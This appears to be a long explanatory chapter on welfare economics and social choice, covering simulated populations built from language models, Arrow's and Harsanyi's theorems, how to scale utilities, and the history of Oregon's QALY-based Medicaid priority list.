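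Simulations that use one language model for everyone are prone to errors shared across the simulated people. If the model overestimates how much people like parking charges, it will make the same mistake for 10,000 simulated people as for 100. Simulations can still come close to a group's distribution of answers without predicting individuals well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports an average gap of about 0.06 between simulated and real distributions of answers to opinion surveys, so about 6% of the simulated answers would have to change for the percentages to match.

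### When it matters who is affected

The planner often needs only a total. A ministry planning new schools needs to know how many children there will be, but not who their parents are. A council that offers befriending to everyone on a list needs only the average gain to calculate WELLBYs, since a point counts the same whoever gains it.

A planner who cares most about people who are badly off also needs to know how widely outcomes vary, and individual predictions can understate this variation. If a model with an R² of 0.2 gives each group of similar people the right average, the standard deviation of its predictions is only √0.2, or about 45%, of the standard deviation of real outcomes. If she treated the predictions as real outcomes, society would look much more equal than it is, with too few people in misery. She could add random variation to restore the right spread and estimate how many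 people are miserable, but she still wouldn't know which ones. Simulated people cause a similar problem because general-purpose language models tend to give stereotypical answers that vary too little, as Ye and colleagues note.

When help is scarce, she has to decide who gets it. In the eviction example, 60 families are going to lose their homes and a support programme has 100 places. If she filled the places at random, she would reach about 6 of those families. Using the model, she would reach about 22, a large gain for an R² of 0.05.

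Making the model more accurate may still be a poor use of money. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a theoretical study by Perdomo, which found that when resources are very scarce, expanding them usually does more good than targeting them better. Suppose the programme has ten places, all for families in the high-risk group. On average, it will reach 2.2 families who would lose their homes. Doubling the places would reach another 2.2, while a better model that identified a group with a 24% risk instead of 22% would add only 0.2.

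### What a policy would change

The people most likely to lose their homes may not be the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose Ann has a 90% chance of eviction, which debt advice would reduce to 85%, and Bob has a 40% chance, which the same advice would reduce to 10%. A perfect predictor of eviction would rank Ann first, but the advice would reduce Bob's risk by six times as much. The planner needs to compare each person's future with and without the policy, but she can observe only one of those futures.

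The best predictors may also be things the planner can't use. In the Dutch contest, the most useful predictor was whether people planned to have children. Knowing people's plans improves a forecast of births, but it doesn't show whether cheaper childcare would change those plans. To find that out, the planner needs to compare people or places that received the policy with similar ones that didn't.

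A policy's average effect can be measured quite precisely even when individual lives are almost unpredictable. Suppose a trial offers a befriending scheme to 5,000 of 10,000 people, chosen at random. Satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scheme raises it by 0.3 points on average. Whether someone was offered the scheme explains only about 0.6% of the variance in satisfaction. But the margin of error on the average effect is about 0.08 points either way, because individual differences largely average out within each group. Salganik and colleagues mention causal evidence of this kind as one way social scientists could understand lives they can't predict.

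Trials are slow and expensive, so a model that could predict their results would be useful. Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on experiments it hadn't trained on, in which people responded to descriptions of situations. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90.5% of the time, and its average error in the size of the effect was 0.224 standard deviations, compared with at least 1.254 for the general-purpose models. In the befriending trial, an error of 0.224 standard deviations would be about 0.45 points of life satisfaction, which is larger than the scheme's effect.

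## Arrow and Harsanyi on combining many preferences into one ranking

Even a planner who had measured everyone's preferences and predicted every policy's effects would still have to combine the results. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol rank three policies:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Ann and Carol prefer X to Y, Ann and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Carol prefer Z to X. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. A committee could still decide by voting on two policies and then putting the winner against the third. But here the policy that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the policy.

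### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could turn people's rankings into a ranking for society. In its usual form, his theorem has five conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
- Society's ranking covers every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society. This is the Pareto principle.
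- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society follows whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule meets all five.

The circle helps explain why. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does. Suppose Ann and Bob are decisive as a pair, and people have the rankings in the table. Ann and Bob both prefer Y to Z, so society does too. Society must then side with either Ann or Bob against the other two people. If it prefers X to Z, it sides with Ann, the only person who does. If it doesn't, it ranks Z at least as high as X, and because it ranks Y above Z, it must also rank Y above X. Only Bob prefers Y to X, so society sides with him.

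Suppose Ann got her way on X and Z, preferring X while Bob and Carol preferred Z. By independence, she will win whenever the three of them rank X and Z like this. Suppose the rankings then change so that Ann's order is X, Z, Y and the others both put Z first. Society prefers X to Z because Ann does, and Z to Y because everyone does, so it must prefer X to Y. Bob and Carol could have ranked X and Y either way, so Ann wins on that pair whatever they think. Repeating this step for other pairs makes her a dictator. In a larger society, the Pareto principle means that the whole population gets its way when everyone agrees, and the same argument keeps finding a smaller group that gets its way when its members agree, until only one person is left.

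Some rules avoid Arrow's impossibility result by giving up one of his conditions. Majority voting works if the options lie on a single scale, such as low to high public spending, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Other rules give up independence. Under the Borda count, a voter with three options gives 2 points to the best, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst. Suppose three people rank the policies X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins with 7 points to X's 6. If the two then move Z to the bottom, X wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank X against Y. Two people whose real order was Y, X, Z could therefore make Y win by pretending to prefer Z to X.

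Developers of language models often use the Borda count without having chosen it. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, then use the logit formula to give each answer one score, as if a single person had made all the choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with enough data, and every pair equally likely to come up, these scores rank answers by Borda count. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training on their choices teaches the model to leave out the grants, which slightly helps most users and badly harms a few. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far training on such choices can fall short of the highest possible average utility. If people choose a worthless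 answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 43% of the highest average, and the standard method guarantees less. An alternative method reaches the limit by finding a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in pairwise votes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this guarantee to overlapping groups of users. These results on average utility assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices are equally random, and these assumptions already determine how one user's utility compares with another's.

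### What comparisons between people allow

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Ann might lose her home under Z while Carol only slightly prefers Z to X, but such a rule treats their preferences the same. Arrow excluded information about the strength of preferences because he doubted that anyone could have it. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes a later interview in which he said he would like to be a utilitarian and asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

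The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when everyone has a cardinal utility function, which measures how strongly they prefer one option to another, but the planner can't compare one person's utility with another's. When the planner ranks two options, independence allows them to use only Ann's scores for those two. If her scores are 6 and 8, a different zero and unit for her scale could turn them into 6 and 800, so they show only which option she prefers. Her score for a third option would give the planner a difference to compare this one with, but independence rules out using it.

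Comparisons between people make other rules possible. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out results that Sen and other economists proved, mostly in the 1970s. The rules in this table all satisfy the Pareto principle and independence, treat people alike, and don't change abruptly when scores change slightly.

| What the planner can compare between people | Rules that remain |
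|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Judge by the person in a fixed position, such as the worst-off |
| The sizes of gains and losses | Add up the utilities |
| Both | Take the average and adjust it for inequality |

The example of Ann and Bob showed that adding up wellbeing requires comparing gains between people, while judging society by its worst-off person requires comparing people's levels of wellbeing. A planner who knows only who is worse off could also judge by the best-off person, or by the one in the middle. To exclude those rules, she needs the further principle that moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes society worse, as long as the first person stays better off. That leaves the worst-off rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

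Hall and colleagues apply these results to a grid operator that must refuse some of the solar power its customers generate. If losing a unit of output costs every customer the same, the operator can minimise the total loss. If it can tell only who loses most, it should minimise the largest loss. If customers' costs differ and it can't check them, it can't use any rule in the table. Hall and colleagues then relax independence by adding a benchmark in which nobody sells power, and maximise the product of the amounts accepted from each customer.

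A planner may not need an exact exchange rate between people. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) recounts Sen's question of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed all the other Romans' losses. Sen proposed ranking one option above another only if it has the higher total at every plausible exchange rate. In the earlier example of policies A and B, A wins unless Ann's true differences are more than one and a half times those she reports. A planner who is sure that the ratio of true to reported differences is between 0.7 and 1.4 can choose A, but one who knows only that it is between 1.2 and 1.8 can't rank the two.

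Like Edgeworth, Pivato points out that people already make similar comparisons between their present and future selves, for example when they decide whether to start therapy. Rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague.

### Measuring utility with gambles

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use one person's choices between gambles to put their preferences on a cardinal scale. Suppose Ann likes outcome P best, Q least and R in between. P scores 1 and Q scores 0. To score R, we offer her a choice between R for certain and a gamble that leads to P or Q. If she is indifferent when the chance of P is 60%, R scores 0.6.

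Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such scores predict all her choices between gambles if her preferences meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- Her preferences don't run in a circle.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- If she prefers one gamble to another, she still does after the same third gamble replaces an equal share of each.

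She then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. Her choices determine the scores except for the zero and the unit, which can be chosen arbitrarily. Many people break the last condition in experiments, so the theory describes consistent preferences better than actual ones.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi applied this theory to society. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the planner's preferences on society's behalf meet them too, and that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

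W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_N u_N.

If society also prefers whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

The proof is easiest to follow with two people. Bob's favourite outcome is Q and his least favourite is P. N is as bad for each person as their least favourite outcome.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| N | 0 | 0 |

One gamble gives a 50% chance of R and a 50% chance of N, so its expected utility is 0.3 for both people. Another gives a 30% chance of P, a 30% chance of Q and a 40% chance of N, which is also worth 0.3 to both. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between these gambles, so the planner must be too. She also ranks gambles by expected utility. If she scores N as 0, then

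0.5 × W(R) = 0.3 × W(P) + 0.3 × W(Q),

and so W(R) = 0.6 × W(P) + 0.6 × W(Q). The 0.6s are Ann's and Bob's utilities for R, so the planner's value for P is the weight on Ann's utility, and her value for Q is the weight on Bob's. The same method works for other outcomes and for more people.

Harsanyi avoided Arrow's result by considering a single set of individual preferences. Arrow requires a rule that works for every possible set, and his independence condition links the rankings the rule gives for different sets. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how the weights should change if someone's preferences change.

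The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights, R wins with 1.2, against 1 for P and 1 for Q. But Bob's scale has no natural unit. Tripling his scores gives 1 for P, 3 for Q and 2.4 for R, so Q wins, although Bob would make the same choices as before. R has the highest total only if one of Bob's original units is worth between two thirds and one and a half times one of Ann's.

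Harsanyi suggested setting the weights with what are now called extended preferences. Carol would imagine living Ann's life under P or Bob's life under Q, with their tastes and circumstances, and choose between gambles on such lives. Her choices would put Ann and Bob on one scale. Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, develops this idea but accepts that people might rank lives differently even if they were fully informed and rational. He therefore counts one life as at least as good as another only when everyone's informed rankings agree. This avoids relying on one person's judgement, but the planner can't compare lives that people disagree about.

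### Whether gambles measure wellbeing

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of wellbeing. Ann's score of 0.6 for R describes which gambles she would accept. Suppose that each person's wellbeing is the square of their score. R gives Ann and Bob 0.36 units of wellbeing each, or 0.72 in total, less than the total of 1 they would get from P or Q. Ann might choose R over a gamble with a 50% chance of P because she is cautious, even though R is only 36% as good for her as P.

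In that case, a planner who adds up the scores is adding up the square roots of people's wellbeing. This favours the worse off, because the same gain raises the square root more for someone who starts with less. Bentham instead proposed adding up wellbeing itself.

Harsanyi thought the risks people accept show how much the outcomes matter to them. This is plausible up to a point, since anyone deciding whether to give up R for a chance of P has to consider how good P is. But two people could find R equally good and still want different odds before giving it up. If caution can vary separately from wellbeing in this way, we can't tell from choices between gambles how much of Ann's 0.6 comes from each.

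### Why a coin toss might be fairer

Now suppose P means Ann gets the only available kidney and Q means Bob gets it. With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner is indifferent between P and Q. Because she follows expected utility theory, she must also be indifferent between giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

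Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that the planner has described the outcomes too briefly. If "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney because the planner picked her", then preferring the coin toss is consistent with expected utility. But if outcomes can include the reasons behind them, a planner could justify almost any pattern of choices.

They can also ask what the planner should do after the coin lands in Ann's favour. The planner can still either give Ann the kidney or toss again, so if tossing is better, the planner should keep tossing forever. Diamond's supporters can answer that Bob has now had his chance. That seems right, but it means that the best choice depends on what might have happened as well as on what can happen now.

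Giving priority to the worse off doesn't solve this problem. Adler's planner transforms each person's wellbeing so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. She then adds the results and takes the expected value of the total. Suppose the scores measure wellbeing and she takes their square roots. The total is 1 whoever wins the coin toss, the same as under P, so she is indifferent between the two, as Harsanyi's planner was.

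She may also overrule a preference that everyone shares. Suppose another option gives Ann and Bob 0.45 each for certain. They both prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, but the planner chooses the certain option because it scores 2 × √0.45, or about 1.34. Adler accepts such conflicts with unanimous preferences under uncertainty. The planner could avoid this conflict by taking square roots of people's expected utilities instead. The coin toss would then score 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41, and beat both P and the certain option, but her own preferences would no longer follow expected utility. By Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who wants a rule other than a weighted sum has to give up one of his assumptions.

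Respecting unanimous preferences is also less compelling when people disagree about the facts. If Ann is sure a new policy will lead to P and Bob is sure it will lead to Q, both will prefer it to R, but at least one of them is wrong. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

### Ways of fixing the scale

A planner who accepts the weighted sum still has to choose the weights. One method is to scale each person's utilities from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. Ann's and Bob's scores already use this scale, so R wins.

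The result depends on which options the planner includes. Suppose someone proposes a new policy that Ann scores at 0.5 and Bob at −2. Both prefer R to it. But Bob's scores now run from −2 to 1, so the planner has to divide the differences between them by three to make the range 1 again. P now beats R by about 1.67 to 1.47, although neither person's view of P or R has changed. Hall and colleagues give a similar example and warn that breaking independence in this way lets people manipulate the result.

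With only two options, equal ranges turn the sum into a majority vote, because each person gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. In Pearce's kindergarten example, a policy would give four children one extra toy each and kill the fifth, and this method would choose it by four votes to one. The planner could instead set each child's range using every life that child might have, so that one more toy would count for almost nothing. But she would then have to decide which lives are possible, and whether the best and worst of them are equally far apart for everyone.

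Another method rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, so each person's weight depends on all their scores rather than just the highest and lowest. Suppose Ann scores five of ten policies at 1 and five at 0, while Bob scores one at 1 and the rest at 0. With equal ranges, a policy Ann likes counts as much as the one Bob likes. The standard deviation is 0.5 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, so with equal variance Bob's single favourite counts for about 1.7 times as much as one of Ann's. This gives more weight to people who care about only a few of the options. However, listing the same policy twice can change the weights, and adding the policy that Bob hates to the earlier example still makes P win.

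The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains over a benchmark. Like the products that Skyrms and Narens proposed, it ranks options the same way whatever units each person's scale uses, so the planner doesn't need weights. If the benchmark is N, P and Q both score 0 and R wins with 0.36. A planner who applies the rule to expected utilities also prefers a coin toss between P and Q, which scores 0.25, to either outcome for certain. She therefore agrees with Diamond and gives up Harsanyi's assumption that society follows expected utility.

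However, the result now depends on the benchmark. If Ann would be at 0 and Bob at −2 without an agreement, P scores 1 × 2 = 2 and R scores 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.56, so P ranks higher. Bob does worse because his fallback is worse, as often happens in bargaining. This may accurately predict what he would settle for, but it seems a poor reason for society to give him less.

### The same sum in different units

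Caradonna and Raines try to explain what it would mean for utilities to share a unit. In the simplest case, an extra £10 raises everyone's utility by 10, however much money they already have. They generalise this from money to any change that a planner can describe without referring to anyone's preferences and can apply, in larger or smaller amounts, to different situations. People's utilities are comparable if some change of this kind always raises everyone's utility by the same amount. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner has to add up the utilities if the planner compares only gains and losses in a shared unit, treats people alike and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions.

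For gambles, the planner could choose as the unit a shift of one percentage point of probability from N to R. This raises both Ann's and Bob's expected utility by 0.006, so their original scores are already in the same unit and R wins. But she could instead choose a shift of the same size from N to another outcome, which Ann scores at 0.6 and Bob at 0.2. That raises Ann's expected utility by 0.006 and Bob's by 0.002. To count these as equal gains, the planner has to triple Bob's scale, and then Q wins.

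Several of the rival methods are this sum of utilities in different units. If everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, as they would if the outcomes were amounts of money for all of them, using a shift of probability from the worst to the best as the unit gives everyone's utilities the same range. For the Nash product, the unit is a change that raises the probability of every outcome except the worst by the same percentage. If the worst outcome scores 0, a 1% change raises everyone's expected utility by 1%, and so raises the logarithm of everyone's utility by the same amount. Adding these logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities.

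Caradonna and Raines partly answer Sen and Weymark. They show that when people's preferences between gambles are diverse enough, the only comparable utilities are von Neumann and Morgenstern's scores in suitable units, the logarithms of those scores, and a family in between. This rules out the squares in the earlier example. But Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel, so someone who thinks wellbeing is the square of the score can reply that wellbeing need not have a shared unit of this kind.

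Sometimes no shared unit exists. If P and Q were the only possible outcomes, any change that helped Ann would harm Bob, so none could raise both their utilities. When several units are possible, Caradonna and Raines leave the choice to further economic or ethical arguments.

Their example of tax reform shows that this choice can reverse which of two taxes does less harm. The taxes would raise the same revenue from three households, one of which has twice the income of each of the others. The first tax falls on a good that the richer household mostly buys, and the second falls on a different good. If the unit is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the first tax does less harm (0.65 versus 0.88). If the planner adds up the money value of each household's loss, the second does less harm (1.31 versus 1.55).

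Caradonna and Raines reject the money total because the utilities behind it have no shared unit. But measuring in percentages counts a 1% increase in consumption the same for every household, so a pound counts half as much for a household with twice the income. The planner still has to decide whether that is an ethical way to compare households.

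## Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments

In 1990 Oregon used a single formula to compare gains in health across a whole population, to decide which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the state-run public insurance for people on low incomes. In 1987 a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, had died after Oregon's Medicaid programme stopped covering the bone marrow transplant he needed. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes how John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, responded by arguing that thousands of poor Oregonians couldn't get even basic care, rather than campaigning for transplants.

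Oregon decided to insure more people and, if money ran short, to cover fewer treatments. A 1989 law set up a commission to rank health services from most to least important. The legislature would decide how far down the list to fund, but it couldn't change the order.

### Cost per year of healthy life

The commission measured health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, the unit that the British Treasury later used to price a point of life satisfaction. It multiplied each year of life by a weight for the person's health, from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (good health), so ten years at a weight of 0.6 counted as 6 QALYs.

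The commission adapted its weights from the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California. The scale starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for a symptom and for each limit on mobility, physical activity and social activity. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) gives the example of someone with a cough (0.257) who is in bed for most of the day (0.077) and can look after herself but not work (0.061). Her weight for that day is 1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605.

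To get its own weights, Oregon surveyed 1,001 residents by telephone in early 1990. They rated 23 symptoms or other problems, as well as limits on everyday life, from 0 to 100, imagining that each was permanent. If someone rated the best state of health 90 and trouble talking 72, trouble talking counted as a loss of 18 points, or 0.18. The commission averaged these losses across respondents.

Oregon also needed to know what each treatment achieved. According to DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, published studies covered too few treatments, so hundreds of specialists estimated the results from experience. For painful periods, they estimated a 90% chance of continued pain and a 10% chance of sexual difficulties without treatment. With treatment, those chances fell to 20% and 5%, with a 75% chance of full recovery. Based on the average ratings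 that women gave these two problems, the expected weight is 0.698 without treatment and 0.926 with it, so the net benefit is 0.228.

The commission then ranked each pair of a condition and a treatment by

cost ÷ (net benefit × years that the benefit lasts).

This is the cost of gaining one QALY, and the cheapest came first.

### One operation or 105 tooth caps

The list became public in May 1990. In 1991 David Hadorn, one of the commission's expert advisers, published the figures behind the list's most notorious result, which was how it ranked capping a tooth against surgery for ectopic pregnancy. In an ectopic pregnancy, an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding.

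| | Cost | Net benefit | Years | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 34.1 | $118 |

The two are practically equal on these rounded figures, and the list ranked tooth caps just above the operation. For the price of one operation, the state could cap about 105 teeth and gain 33.6 QALYs, almost as many as the operation would gain.

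According to DiPrete and Coffman, the list conflicted with every commissioner's judgement, and the commission abandoned the formula. The commissioners concluded that it could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. But the formula was supposed to include importance, because a patient with a more serious condition has more health to regain. Either the commission had measured the benefits badly, or it was wrong to add them up in this way.

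### How good the data were

Some of the weights were clearly wrong. Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea lowered a person's score by 0.370, while seizures, blackouts or coma lowered it by only 0.114. This happened because of the order of the questions. Interviewers first described someone who was in hospital, confined to bed or a wheelchair, in need of help to eat and prone to losing consciousness. They then described the same person without the loss of consciousness, and the commission used the difference between the two ratings as the weight for losing consciousness. The weight therefore measured how much worse a coma makes life for someone who is already extremely ill. In California, where people rated whole descriptions and a statistical model separated out the effects, losing consciousness lowered the score by 0.407.

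The survey was also confusing, and some 38% of people gave at least one logically inconsistent answer, such as rating ear pain above the best possible health. When the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, corrected for these answers, 7% of treatments moved by ten or more places, but none moved into or out of coverage. However, it tested a later list, which ranked treatments mainly by broad category. The corrections could have mattered more for the 1990 list, which relied entirely on the formula.

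*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's rankings with published estimates of cost-effectiveness.

| Oregon's list | Correlation with published estimates | Correlation with Oregon's own data |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −0.08 | 0.99 |
| 1991 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 1992 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The commission applied its formula correctly in 1990, but the resulting list had essentially no correlation (−0.08) with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The later lists agreed better with those estimates, even though they relied much more on the commissioners' judgement and the 1990 list was the one meant to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness. Published estimates also contain errors, so even a perfect list wouldn't have had a correlation of 1 with them, but its correlation should have been higher than that of the 1990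 list.

### Why a ranking favours overestimates

Even if the errors had been random, ranking the treatments would have made those errors matter more. Suppose 100 treatments each have a true benefit of 0.30, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, so the top treatment will appear to have a benefit of about 0.55. The average excess would be about 1.5 standard errors with 10 treatments and 3.2 with 1,000. The highest estimate tends to be too high, even though no individual estimate is biased, because a treatment is more likely to come first if its error is in its favour.

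A planner can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + r × (estimate − average),

where r is the variance of the true benefits divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, r is 0.5, and an estimate of 0.50 becomes 0.40 when the average is 0.30. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this correction doesn't change their order. It changes the order only when some are less reliable than others, by moving those closer to the average.

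The commission's formula was especially sensitive to errors in the estimated benefits of treating minor conditions. If the estimate for a tooth cap was off by up to 0.04, the true cost per QALY could be anywhere from $79 to $238. For the operation, the same error gives a range of only $112 to $125. A list like this will therefore tend to have too many minor treatments near both the top and the bottom.

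People also seem to overstate how bad minor conditions are. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, cite a survey about a small cyst on the hand that hurts mildly once a month. People rated life with the cyst at 92 on average, where 0 is as bad as death and 100 is perfect health. Taken literally, that rating makes curing about 12 cysts as good as preventing one death. People gave lower ratings of benefit when Baron and Ubel first asked them whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing death.

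If the true benefit of a tooth cap were 0.01 instead of 0.08, each QALY would cost $950, and caps would rank far below the operation. Better measurement could have removed this embarrassing result without a change to the formula. But the formula would still have ranked 900 tooth caps above one operation if the caps were cheap enough.

### Whether many small benefits can outweigh a life

Many people think no number of tooth caps should outweigh saving a life. Each of the 105 patients gains the equivalent of about four months of good health, while the woman with the ectopic pregnancy gains 34 years. None of the 105 has a claim nearly as strong as hers, and no single person experiences their combined gain of 33.6 QALYs.

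If this position applies to every benefit smaller than a life, Medicaid would have to fund any treatment with a slight chance of preventing a death before it paid for any hip replacements. Yet people accept small risks of death for small benefits in their own lives, such as when they drive to a restaurant.

A compromise is to let large numbers count only when each person's benefit is fairly serious. Curing many people of paralysis could then outweigh saving one life, but capping teeth couldn't. This compromise runs into trouble because the severity of conditions varies by degrees. Suppose that preventing one death matters less than preventing 100 cases of something slightly less bad, that preventing one of those cases matters less than preventing 100 cases of something slightly less bad again, and so on down to toothache. If the planner's ranking isn't circular, preventing one death then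 matters less than preventing some very large number of toothaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that the principle fails at some step, even though the conditions on either side are nearly the same.

Adding up benefits looks more reasonable if people choose before they know what they will need. Suppose 106 people all expect to need a tooth cap, and one of them, chosen by chance, will have an ectopic pregnancy. They can afford insurance for the caps or the operation, but not both. The caps give each person 0.32 QALYs for certain, while the operation gives each a 1 in 106 chance of 34.1 QALYs, which is also 0.32 on average. Most people would probably choose cover for the operation. That suggests that 0.08 was too high a value for a tooth cap, or that people particularly want to avoid disaster. It doesn't show that a planner should never weigh caps against lives, because if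 all 106 preferred the caps, paying for the operation instead would overrule everyone.

### The rule of rescue

Hadorn thought the list failed because it ignored the rule of rescue. The ethicist Albert Jonsen had used this term in 1986 for people's feeling that they must save someone in imminent danger of death, as when they search for a lost climber without asking what the search costs. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes Jonsen, who gave the impulse "great moral significance" but also thought it could become a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational".

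*Expensive care?* describes the rule as a special duty that doctors and nurses owe to identifiable people in their care. This doesn't quite fit Oregon, because nobody knew who would have an ectopic pregnancy when the commission drew up the list. But the commissioners could foresee that a particular woman would arrive at a hospital and that staff would have to turn her away. A planner who can't expect anyone to follow a ranking at that point has a practical reason to change it in advance.

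The rule has affected decisions elsewhere. In 2005 a local health authority in England refused to pay for a patient's breast cancer drug, Herceptin, and reversed its decision after the health secretary questioned it. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* treats this as a case of public feeling overriding a calculation. A survey of 3,080 Australian adults, *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines*, found that people cared less about getting the most health from a budget than about helping patients who are expensive to treat.

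The strongest objection is that money spent on an identified patient is then unavailable for unidentified patients, some of whom may also die. Kitzhaber made a similar argument after Coby Howard's death. It is a good argument against favouring people just because we know their names, but it is less effective against giving priority to anyone who would otherwise die, identified or not.

### Why people object to their own rankings

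Baron and Ubel offer another explanation for the objections to Oregon's list. They suggest that people who look at a ranking give too little attention to cost. They cite a study in which people chose between two road safety programmes, one that would save 100 lives for $55 million and another that would save 30 lives for $12 million. Most chose the larger programme. But when similar people had to say how many lives the larger programme would need to save to be as attractive as the smaller one, they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that they thought the smaller one was better.

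To see whether the same thing happens with medical treatments, Baron and Ubel asked people on the internet to rate the benefits of 16 treatments. They divided the ratings by the costs and showed each person the resulting list. People tended to want the more expensive treatments moved up. The average correlation between a treatment's cost and a person's wish to move it up was 0.40. The correlation was no lower in a second version, where the list showed how many patients $1 million could treat before showing the cost of treating one.

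Some researchers had suggested that people would accept a list based on a different question, the person trade-off. Someone might rate a condition halfway between death and good health, which implies that curing 100 people of it is worth saving 50 lives. But if the same person would rather save 25 lives than cure those 100 people, the condition should have a weight of at least 0.75 when the planner decides how to spend public money. Baron and Ubel made lists from answers to such questions too, but people still wanted to move the expensive treatments up, with a correlation of 0.43.

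These experiments show that people's ratings can conflict with their reactions to rankings, but they don't show which is mistaken. Expensive treatments often save lives, so someone who moves them up may be neglecting cost or may believe that saving lives should come first. Baron and Ubel accept that the rule of rescue could also be part of the reason. They recommend that officials who dislike a ranking repeat the measurements more carefully instead of rearranging the list by intuition.

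Oregon's commissioners rearranged the list by sorting treatments into 17 ranked categories. Treatments that prevent death from a sudden illness and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care came second, and treatments that make little or no difference came last. The commissioners considered benefit and cost within each category, then moved individual treatments by hand.

### Disability and whose ratings count

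In 1992 the federal government rejected this version as well. Government lawyers thought it conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the people who answered the telephone survey might have been prejudiced against disabled people. The commission denied any bias but removed the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman say that the commissioners then relied more on their own judgement, and used it to reflect many of the values the public had expressed, including those in the survey.

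The survey gave some support to the lawyers' concern. The Office of Technology Assessment found 12 conditions that were rated significantly differently by people who had experienced them and people who hadn't, and in all 12 cases those with experience thought the condition was less bad. For example, the penalty for using a walker or wheelchair was 0.238 based on the ratings of the 78 people who had used one, and 0.385 based on everyone else's. Some of the 78 may have needed it only briefly, so their answers are weaker evidence about life with a permanent disability. But the difference fits Kahneman and Sugden's claim that people underestimate how much they will adapt.

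A planner who uses the ratings of people with experience will value disabled people's lives more highly, but will also see less reason to prevent disability. The table shows the QALYs that each set of ratings gives for 20 years.

| | Ratings by people without experience | Ratings by people with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the life of someone who uses a wheelchair | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Saving the life of someone in good health | 20 | 20 |
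| Preventing the need for a wheelchair | 7.7 | 4.8 |

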